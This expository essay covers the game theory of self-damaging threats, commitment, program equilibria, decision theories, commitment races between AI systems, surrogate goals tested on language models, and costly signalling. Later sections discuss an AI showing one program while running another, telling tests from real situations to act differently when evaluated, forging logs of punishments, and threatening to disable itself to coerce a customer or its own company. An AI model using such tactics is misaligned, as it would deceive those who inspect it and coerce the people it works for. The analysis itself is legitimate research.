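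Gauthier applies the test to a puzzle of Kavka's in which someone must intend to harm himself. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks drinking could not be rational, because by morning it would only make you ill. Gauthier thinks you should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

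This is self-damage with no further benefit, but Gauthier approves of it because the plan as a whole has left the agent better off. Once B has refused, A's plan has not left A better off, so on Gauthier's later theory, as on Kavka's view, A should back down, and a rational A who knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

The test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to him and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, and he gets 5 without it, so he would like to promise his help. But if it turns out to be worth nothing, he will be better off having promised nothing, and will have no reason to help. The neighbour can foresee this and, given the chance of getting no help in return, expects 8 from the exchange. Staying out of it is worth 9 to the neighbour,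 so there is no deal.

Gauthier's answer is to judge whole policies. Suppose A makes the same threat to ten rivals and gains 54 units from the nine that pay. If A then causes the fault against the tenth and loses 4 units, it still has 50, more than it would have had without the policy. Causing the fault can then be rational, although A would have been better off not threatening that rival.

Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried them out. If the fault took 100 units from A, causing it would leave A at −46, so A could not sincerely adopt a policy that included causing it. A rational agent could thus carry out a threat knowing that it would lose part of its capacity, but not if it would lose everything it has. Gauthier adds that even modest threats may be rational only among agents that are not fully rational, because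 a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting them.

Parfit objects to a similar revision that Gauthier made to his theory of dispositions. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer once saved my life, because I would otherwise have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Over my whole life, the disposition has been good for me. Now you demand the coconut, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. I will soon be free if I hand it over, but I will die if I refuse. Past benefits seem a poor reason to refuse. They seem an equally poor reason for A to cause the fault against its tenth rival, because A keeps its 54 units whatever it does next.

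### Why both versions may fail

MacIntosh makes this point, which he calls the reversion problem, against both Gauthier's early and late theories. A's best disposition before B answers is to carry out threats, but once B has refused, it is to back down. If A should act only on dispositions that are rational to have, it should drop the old one as soon as B refuses. Under the early theory, A should then act just as it would under the ordinary view that the theory was meant to replace. B foresees this and refuses.

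Assurances have the same problem. Once B has done its work for A, A does best by intending to keep its 4 units. Gauthier tried to change how agents judge their acts without changing what they want, and MacIntosh thinks this is why both theories fail. A wants capacity throughout the encounter, so it always has a reason to do whatever yields the most at that point.

MacIntosh also finds the later theory inconsistent. Suppose a nation could have its leaders brainwashed into wanting revenge, and that this would almost certainly prevent an attack. Under Gauthier's rule for acts, the nation should do so, because it would otherwise be worse off. But the brainwashing would produce the kind of intention that his rule for intentions forbids. The theory also protects the nation from the unlikely disaster of having to carry out its threat by exposing it to the much more likely disaster of being attacked.

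A has less at stake if it makes no threat, since it loses only a chance to take 6 units from B. The inconsistency still arises for A, because changing its own preferences could raise its expected capacity.

MacIntosh proposes that the agent first change its aim. If intending the fault would serve A's present aim, A should come to want something that the fault would achieve. For instance, A could acquire an α of 0.6 towards B whenever B refuses a demand, which is enough to make A cause the fault. A would then have no reason to change back, because backing down would no longer serve what it wants.

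This avoids the reversion problem by giving up the assumption that A has no spite. The new A is vengeful because the old A expected to gain from being vengeful. By the old A's standard, a refusal still leads to a loss of 4 units. MacIntosh's theory therefore makes the fault rational for the new A, but does not show that it is rational for an agent that still cares only about its own capacity.

### When the choice has already gone

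So far, A has always had a choice after B's refusal. A could instead set up a separate program that nobody can stop, which trips the line if B's payment hasn't arrived by noon. The program would then cause the fault, so there is no need to explain why A would choose to cause it at noon. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only in cases like this, where an earlier commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out.

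Gauthier used a similar device to argue that the choice hardly matters. In the toxin puzzle, you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. If this would convince the scholar, it would be worth an unpleasant night. Gauthier argued that it would be better still to make up your mind to drink and sleep in your own bed. That is true only for someone who can make up his mind in that way, whereas being tied down works for anyone because it leaves nothing to decide in the morning.

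It's less clear that an A with such a program harms itself knowingly. The loss is self-damage, because A set up the program itself. But if A expects B to pay with probability 0.9, it sees only a 10 per cent chance of losing anything, far from the practical certainty the Model Penal Code requires. A has therefore knowingly risked damaging itself, which falls short of doing so knowingly. The Law Commission's test gives the same answer, because A's purpose is to be paid, and if it succeeds there is no fault.

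By one minute to noon, A may be quite certain that it is about to lose 4 units. This certainty doesn't make the loss a knowing choice, because by then A can no longer affect it. If A could still cancel the program, letting it run would be a choice, and A would be harming itself as knowingly as if it had tripped the line directly.

A bet instead leaves the choice in place but makes backing down worse for A. If A has staked 5 units on not backing down, it knowingly gives up 4 units by carrying out the threat to avoid losing 5. Lewis, Kavka and Gauthier could all call that rational, and A needs neither spite nor a special theory of rationality to carry out the threat.

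Changing A's preferences is harder to classify. Parfit argues that someone could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but their own desires or dispositions stopped them. A vengeful A that can't bring itself to back down has therefore still chosen the fault, knowing the damage it will do. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing, as when someone speeds to hospital with a patient, from risking a deliberate killing, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. Setting up the program is like speeding to hospital, because A deliberately risks damage to itself. If A instead makes itself vengeful, it risks later choosing to damage itself, as the young man risks later choosing to kill.

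An observer could tell them apart by offering A a way to stop the fault after B has refused. The A with the program would accept at once and save its 4 units, while the vengeful A would decline.

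## How an AI system could bind itself, and how others can respond

A can make B give in if A is vengeful or has an unstoppable program, because in either case A won't back down after B refuses. People find it hard to put themselves in either position. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He remarks that things would have gone badly if she had been able to commit herself to anything she liked. An AI system may come much closer to having that ability than people do.

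### Commitment by code

Software can change its goals by editing itself, whereas Kavka's nation needed a programme of re-education before it could sincerely intend to retaliate. If A keeps the weight α that it gives to B's losses in a file, it only has to replace a 0 with 0.6. Kokotajlo makes the same contrast with Inigo Montoya, a fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge only after a man has murdered his father. Few real systems store their goals in a form that is so easy to edit. A language model would have to retrain itself and then check that it had acquired the intended goal, which is the difficulty Salib raised about successors.

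It is easier for A to hand the decision to a simple program than to change its own goals. The program that trips the line at noon is an example. But such a program is crude, so if a network failure delays the payment, the fault occurs even though B gave in.

An AI system's code can also be open to others, so B could read A's code to find out what A will do. Schelling's householder had to judge a stranger's resolve from his bloodshot eyes.

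### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

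The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two CliqueBots cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection.

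A can use the same trick for extortion. Suppose that B can pay 6 units or refuse, that A can cause the fault or leave the line alone, and that they act at the same time. If they simply choose actions, B refuses, which saves it 6 units whatever A does, and A leaves the line alone, which saves it 4 units whatever B does. Now suppose they submit programs instead, and A submits this one:

```
read B's program
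if B's program is "pay 6 units":
    leave the line alone
otherwise:
    cause the fault
```

If B submits "pay 6 units", A's program leaves the line alone and B loses 6. If B submits anything else, the fault occurs and B loses at least 8, so B does best to pay. A can't do better either, because 6 units is the most it can get in this game. The two programs therefore form an equilibrium in which A never has to damage itself.

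However, "never cause the fault" and "never pay" also form an equilibrium. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. B can't guarantee itself a loss smaller than 8, because A can always cause the fault. If A could demand any sum instead of a fixed 6 units, it might therefore extract anything from 0 to 8, and the theory doesn't determine how much.

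A's program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs of this type will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Similarly, if B's program were "pay six units", with the number spelled out, A's program would cause the fault even though B was paying.

A more robust version would look for a proof that B's program pays. Duclaux and colleagues discuss one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.

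Proofs of this kind are hard to find for large neural networks. B could instead run a copy of A and watch what it does after a refusal. If A also runs a copy of B, each simulation starts another and the chain may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by having a small probability of acting without running a simulation. If that probability were 5 per cent for each program, the chain would end after 20 programs on average.

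### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

None of this works if A can show B one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only possible outcomes in (non-random) program equilibrium are those of the ordinary game. In the power-line example, B would show a program that pays and run one that doesn't, while A would show a program that carries out the threat and run one that avoids losing A's own 4 units. They would end up where they started, with no payment and no fault.

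B can just hand over its 6 units, so it is mainly A that has to be believed. B needs evidence that the code it has read is running and controls the breaker. It also needs to know that nobody can stop the code before noon, including A's company, which owns the machines and would rather keep its 4 units once B has refused. B must also understand the code, which is much easier with five lines than with A's weights.

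Tests are a poor substitute for seeing the program itself. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs cannot reliably infer how it will behave on others. If A could tell a test from a real refusal, it could carry out its threat in every test and back down when the refusal was real. They compare this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that someone is testing them.

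A could also make a promise that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments of this kind, such as disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions. Others can easily see whether the line went down after B refused, so A could deposit the 5 units from its bet in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, and forfeit them if B refused and the line stayed up. B would then have to trust only the contract and its source of information about the line.

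### The price of a policy of threatening

As before, the threat is worth making when the probability p that B yields exceeds 0.4. A accepts the risk of self-damage in advance because the expected payments outweigh it.

Repeating the threat changes what A knows. With a single rival and a p of 0.9, the damage is too unlikely for A to be causing it knowingly under the Model Penal Code. If A instead binds itself to make the same threat to 100 rivals, each of which independently yields with probability 0.9, it can expect to gain 540 units in payments and lose 40 to about ten faults. The chance that every rival pays is about 1 in 38,000, so A is practically certain that its policy will damage it, although it can't say which rival will refuse. An agent can therefore knowingly harm itself by adopting a policy, even when no single threat in the policy meets that standard.

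### What decision theories recommend after a refusal

If A has not bound itself by any of these methods, what it does after B refuses depends on how it reasons. If A follows causal decision theory, it compares the future effects of its possible acts, so it backs down and saves its 4 units. It could still choose to bind itself beforehand, because doing so can cause B to pay.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations. If A thought at the outset that B would yield with probability 0.9, the policy of threatening and following through was worth 5 units, so A should follow through even after B refuses. Gauthier's later theory included an exception for apocalyptic threats, which updateless decision theory lacks. Even if A stood to lose 100 units from the fault, it would carry out the threat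 as long as it had initially put the probability of B yielding above about 0.943.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a related theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a generalisation of Dai's, and lists Gauthier's 1994 work among its relatives. An agent that follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The two rules look similar on paper. Given an observation x, causal decision theory picks the act a that maximises

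E(V | do(act = a), observation = x),

and functional decision theory picks the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is its map of what depends on what. "Do" means setting one variable and recalculating only what depends on it. An agent using causal decision theory compares its options by changing the act and treating the observation as settled. Under functional decision theory, it changes the output of its whole decision procedure for the input x, so a prediction based on that procedure changes too.

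Suppose B predicts A's choice by running A's decision procedure, is right 90 per cent of the time, and pays if it predicts that A would cause the fault. If the procedure outputs "cause the fault", A expects (0.9 × 6) − (0.1 × 4) = 5. If it outputs "back down", B pays only when its prediction is wrong, and A expects 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If A follows functional decision theory, it therefore causes the fault, even when it can see that B has already refused.

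The same reasoning makes B a difficult target. Suppose A predicts B with the same accuracy and threatens B only if it expects B to pay. If B's procedure outputs "pay", B expects to lose 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units. If it outputs "refuse", A threatens only by mistake, and B expects to lose 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units. B therefore refuses, even after A has threatened it by mistake. Like Parfit's threat-ignorer, B is prepared to lose 8 units when it could have lost 6 by paying.

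### Objections to refusing blackmail

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls this advice "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

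The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, with an example in which the agent destroys itself. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put a bomb in that box if she foresaw that you would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she did foresee this and that the bomb is there. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because if your decision procedure selected that box, she would almost certainly have left the bomb out and you would have saved $100.

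A policy of taking the left-hand box does almost no harm, because the predictor hardly ever puts a bomb in front of people who follow it. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb, and he argues that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the best one. Parfit and MacIntosh made the same objection to carrying out failed threats.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents that follow functional decision theory end up with more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on the period one counts. Once a threat has arrived, an agent that pays does better, but over a lifetime an agent that refuses may do better because it receives fewer threats. Even this lifetime advantage depends on the agent's environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory.

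Functional decision theory also leaves unclear when one process counts as a prediction of another. MacAskill observes that a predictor might rely on something as crude as nationality, without running anything like the agent's decision procedure. The theory then seems to treat the prediction as a mere correlation. If B judges A by the record of A's developer, for example, A's procedure doesn't influence B's forecast, so A might follow the theory and still back down. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

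Schwarz thinks a designer could get the benefits more simply by giving a causal decision theorist a sense of pride, so that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. This again uses spite as a commitment device. To predict whether A or B will accept damage, we may not need to know whether their resolve comes from their preferences or from their theory of rationality.

### When both sides bind themselves

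In the cases so far, only one side has been unable to give way. The table shows what happens in the other cases if each side knows whether the other has bound itself. A's gain or loss is listed first.

| | B is free to yield | B has bound itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A is free to back down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A has bound itself to cause the fault if B refuses | +6, −6 | −4, −8 |

A has no reason to bind itself if it learns in time that B can't yield, and B yields if it learns in time that A can't back down. Each therefore wants the other to discover its commitment in time. If both bind themselves before learning of the other's commitment, A carries out its threat, B still doesn't yield, and both lose.

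Kokotajlo calls this the commitment races problem. It affects consequentialists, which he defines as agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they make threats that are likely to work and give in to threats they believe. The race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits itself, not strictly on clock time.

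The incentive to hurry is strong even when a collision is likely. Suppose A must decide whether to bind itself without knowing whether B already has. A gains 6 units by binding itself if B is still free and loses 4 if B is already bound, so A should do it if the chance that B is already bound is below 0.6. If B expects A to bind itself against any rival that is still free, B will lose 6 by waiting. B loses nothing if it binds itself in time and 8 if it does so too late, so it should bind itself unless the chance of being too late is above 0.75. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is already bound, both bind themselves.

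This can happen even if neither side is aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They have different formulas for a fair division, so a request that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Both would have benefited from more thought beforehand, but each had a reason to commit itself before it learned too much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so an agent that does this runs the same risk.

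Even if people seldom ruin each other in this way, Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might, because they can make devastating commitments more easily, others may find it harder to retaliate against them, and concern for their reputation may restrain them less. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Making a collision less costly

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents have less need to hurry than Kokotajlo supposes. An agent only needs to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and until then it can think for as long as it likes. It can also make its punishments graduated. Suppose two agents each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. Each punishment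 triggers a further, smaller one, and the shares settle at 47 per cent each.

The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent might do well to make an exception for opponents that had bound themselves without knowing about the exception. But then agents would benefit from binding themselves early, before learning of the exception, and the race to do so would begin again. This leaves only the narrower claim that gradual punishments keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

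B could also yield at random. If it yields 39 per cent of the time, A expects (10 × 0.39) − 4 = −0.1 from a threat and has no reason to make one. If A threatens anyway, B sometimes avoids the fault, which it never would if it always refused. This deters A only if A knows B's policy before it commits itself, so it doesn't help when each commits without knowing the other's policy.

Another approach makes losing less destructive without settling who wins. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes for everyone. In one example, a version of Chicken, each player loses 9 if both dare. Before playing, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the papers determine what they do. If both write "dare", they crash with a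 5 in 12 chance and otherwise both swerve, so each expects to lose only 2.

The agreement, which also involves payments between the players, turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Because this leaves the strategic structure unchanged, Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect the players to write what they would otherwise have done. Someone determined to dare can therefore accept the agreement without giving up any bargaining power. However, both players must bind themselves to it before the game begins.

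### Surrogate goals

The target of a threat can achieve something similar without the threatener's agreement by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann described in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

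In the power-line example, B's company could make B mind A destroying 4 units of A's own capacity as much as B minds losing 8 units itself. A could then demand 6 units by threatening to damage only itself, rather like the toddler who held her breath. If B refuses and A follows through, A still loses 4 units, but B, the third party, loses nothing. If B yields, it still loses 6.

For this to work, A must believe that B treats the two threats alike. A also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, because both are worth the same to it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making B somewhat less likely to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who doesn't know about the surrogate goal will make the original threat and meet more resistance than the principal wanted. A would be harder to redirect if it were spiteful, because with an α of 0.6, carrying out the original threat gives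 it a utility of 0.8, while damaging only itself gives it −4.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. If the surrogate goal worked properly, a model would give in to the surrogate threat as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat before adopting the goal.

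They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step had its own prompt, so the model didn't know when it responded that the original threat was harmless.
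- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, though GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. An agent that minds burning money might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by a little over 5 when models reasoned before answering and more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt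 also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because its side effects were smaller.

Oesterheld and colleagues used old models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the results, and their version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023. Current models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, or might reason that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse. The default behaviour was also partly artificial. Some models had seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to make the responses more varied and to discourage models from treating pointless threats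 like real ones.

The experiments tested only the target's choice of whether to give in. No threatener had to decide whether to believe that the target had the surrogate goal. A developer who can install a surrogate goal with a prompt or a few lines of surrounding code can also remove it after A has inspected B. A would therefore have the same reason to doubt B's surrogate goal that B has to doubt A's threat.

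## Self-inflicted damage as a signal

If B can't inspect A's code or goals, it has to judge A by what A does. A may then damage itself to show B what kind of agent A is.

### What makes damage informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a worker might pay for an education that taught her nothing useful, because completing it would show employers that she was able. Less able workers could get the same degree, but the effort would outweigh the benefit of the better job. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that animals signal in a similar way. A peacock's tail is a handicap, and only a healthy peacock can survive with a large one. In both theories, an act is informative because those who lack the quality it signals would lose more than they gained by it.

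Suppose A is either resolute, meaning that it would cause the fault if B took one of its orders, or irresolute, meaning that it would back down. B can't tell which. A reputation for resolve is worth 5 units to A in either case, because B then leaves its orders alone. A can try to earn this reputation by burning out some of its own machines where B can see. A resolute A is ready to fight because it has idle machines that can take over most of the work. These also limit its loss from the burnout to 3 units. An irresolute A has no idle machines and would lose 7.

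The resolute A gains 5 − 3 = 2 by damaging itself, while the irresolute A would get 5 − 7 = −2. Only the resolute A does it, so B can believe what it sees. In general, if the reputation is worth V and the damage costs the two kinds c(resolute) and c(irresolute), the signal works when

c(resolute) < V ≤ c(irresolute).

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) gives the right-hand part of this condition for signals of quality: the weaker type must lose at least as much by sending the signal as it would gain by imitating the stronger type. If both kinds of A lost 4 units from the damage, both would accept it, and B would learn nothing from it.

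A can also convince B with less damage. If the losses to irresolute and resolute agents both shrink in proportion to the damage, A needs only 5/7 of the original amount. An irresolute agent would then lose exactly 5, while the resolute one loses about 2.1.

Even so, a resolute A may be better off if nobody can send such signals. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, and that A gets 2.5 units when B believes this. If A can only do the full amount of damage or none, a resolute A ends up with 2 units, less than if signalling were impossible. It still burns its machines, because B would otherwise conclude that it was irresolute.

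A loses nothing when a threat succeeds, but it loses 3 units by sending this signal, even when the signal succeeds. A therefore knows that it will harm itself. The harm to B is mild, since B loses only the orders it would otherwise have taken.

### Making an example of B

A could instead cause the fault to impress an onlooker, C, even if B has done nothing to provoke it. Burning its own machines would show that A can bear a loss, but attacking B also shows that A will hurt a rival. Suppose a resolute A loses 4 units from the fault and an irresolute A loses 7, and that C will give up an order worth 6 to an agent it believes is resolute. A resolute A then gains 2 by attacking B, while an irresolute A would lose 1, so C can tell from the attack that A is resolute.

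A larger audience gives A more reason to attack, but it also makes the attack weaker evidence that A is resolute. With two onlookers, the reputation is worth 12 units, so even an irresolute A would attack B. To set itself apart, a resolute A would have to cause a fault that would make an irresolute agent lose at least 12 units. If all the losses grow in proportion, the resolute A loses about 6.9 units from this fault and B loses about 13.7, which is more than B would lose if fewer rivals were watching.

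*Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) models a population in which agents can advertise their punishments. The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's past moves. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner −1. Punishers cooperate, but if their partner defects, they give up p to make it lose q. They can then give up a further θ to let future partners know. "Fearful" defectors cooperate with punishers who have advertised and defect against everyone else. Agents tend to copy those who do better.

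In simulations with 100 agents, punishment without advertising increased cooperation only when the defector lost more than three times as much as the punisher. When advertising required almost no sacrifice (θ = 0.01), about 70 per cent of agents cooperated if the defector lost more than 1.5 times as much as the punisher, and close to half did even when the punisher lost more than the defector. The ratio of these losses in the power-line example is 2. If the model's results carried over, that would be too low for punishment alone to increase cooperation, but high enough when combined with advertising that required little sacrifice.

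Advertising that took more from the punishers' payoffs still increased cooperation in most cases, except when punishment was already very efficient. But at high values of θ, the average payoff fell even as cooperation rose, because the punishers lost so much by advertising.

Cimpeanu and Han also claim that advertising helps punishers against ordinary defectors, who ignore it. Their own payoffs suggest the opposite. With p = 1, q = 3 and θ = 1, if a share x of the population are punishers and the rest are ordinary defectors, the average payoffs are

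x − 3(1 − x) for a punisher and −x for a defector.

These are equal at x = 3/5. Below that share, punishers do worse and die out, and above it they spread. Without the payoff lost to advertising, the threshold is only 1/2. Advertising helps because of the fearful defectors, who do better than ordinary defectors wherever there are punishers. Punishers in turn do better than fearful defectors, because fearful defectors still defect against each other.

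No agent in this model can advertise a punishment that it hasn't carried out. The signal is honest by assumption, whereas in Spence's theory it is honest because a liar would lose more than it gained. Software agents might find it easy to fake a punishment. An irresolute A could show C a forged log of an attack on B, or stage an attack on a machine that it secretly owned.

### Withdrawing one's own work

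A can also threaten someone who depends on its work by saying it will disable itself. Suppose a customer relies on 4 units of A's capacity and would lose 8 if A shut those units down. A could then harm the customer directly by damaging itself, without using a power line. The customer is a third party, though A could make the same threat to its own company.

Labour strikes are the closest human comparison. Strikers give up their wages so that their employer loses their work. A strike can also signal that a union has large savings. Suppose a pay rise is worth 10 to a union, and each day on strike costs it 1 if its savings are large and 3 if they are small. A four-day strike would cost 4 with large savings and 12 with small savings, so only a union with large savings would plan one. If the employer had known about the savings from the start, the two sides could have agreed on the same pay rise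 without a strike.

Strikers can go back to work, which gives the employer a reason to settle. If A wiped itself completely, the customer would have nothing to gain by giving in afterwards. A therefore does better to shut down its units reversibly, one at a time.

Strikes also fail if the employer can easily replace the strikers. Training new workers takes time, but A's company may be able to start a saved copy of A within minutes. The customer would then lose almost nothing, so the threat would have no force.

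### Costs paid now and costs paid on backing down

When A burns machines, it loses something whatever happens next, whereas it loses its earlier bet of 5 units only if it backs down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls the first method sinking costs and the second tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilises troops, and ties its hands when it makes a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning.

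Sinking costs and the bet work differently once B has refused. If A has burned 3 units, they are gone whether or not it causes the fault. An A that cares only about its own capacity would still lose 4 more by causing the fault, so it backs down. Sinking costs can therefore reveal resolve that A already has, but can't create it. The bet can create resolve, because A would now lose more by backing down than by causing the fault.

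In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The power-line example shows why both could be true. When B yields and hands over 6 units, A keeps all 6 if it made the bet, but only 3 if it burned machines. But if B refuses, the bet forces A to cause a fault it might otherwise have avoided.

Fearon also finds that leaders never bluff with either method: they never send such a signal and then fail to act when challenged. He notes that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers a model in which bluffing is possible. Mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money at once and makes victory more likely if war comes.

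Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later, whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A signaller incurs reducible costs now but can offset them by carrying out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little to help win a war, but it reduced what the United States stood to lose by fighting one.

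Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory and incurred a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | What A might do | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Burn out its own machines | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
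| Tied hands | Bet that it won't back down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Leave some machines idle every month from now on | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Pay now for backup power that will soften the fault's effect on itself | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With the first three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at each step. People may take a small sacrifice as a sign of weakness, which is a problem for an A that wants to do as little damage as theory allows. However, the participants judged an abstract story with nothing at stake, and an AI system in B's position might judge differently.

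### An option that need not be used

A may benefit from being able to damage itself even if it never does so. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, show this with a game that we can adapt to the power line. Suppose A and B must each choose day or night for maintenance. If both choose night, A gets 5 and B gets 1. If both choose day, A gets 1 and B gets 5. If they choose differently, both get 0. Before they choose, A can burn 2 units in front of B.

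If A burned 2 units and then chose day, it would get −1 at best. It could have guaranteed at least 0 by choosing day without burning anything. So if B sees A burn 2 units, B should expect A to choose night, and should choose night as well. A then gets 5 − 2 = 3.

Now suppose A burns nothing. B can work out that A could have had 3 by burning, whereas choosing day would give A at most 1. B should therefore expect A to choose night here too. Both choose night, and A gets its full 5 units without any damage. Ben-Porath and Dekel extend this result to a larger class of games, provided the player with the option to burn can do so in small enough amounts.

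The argument assumes that B follows every step and that A expects it to. It also fails if B can respond to A's burning by burning units of its own, because B can then insist on day just as convincingly, and the player who burns last has the advantage. Ben-Porath and Dekel contrast this with signals about what a player is like. If A has shown that it has idle machines, B can't change that by burning some of its own.

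### When everyone can afford the damage

All of these signals depend on the damage being a substantial loss to someone. Suppose A's company keeps a copy of A and can restore everything that A destroys for 0.1 units. If B believes the signal, A then gains 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 whether or not it is resolute. Since both types of A can send the signal, a B that knows about the copy ignores it, and a resolute A can no longer prove its resolve this way, though it may be just as determined as before.

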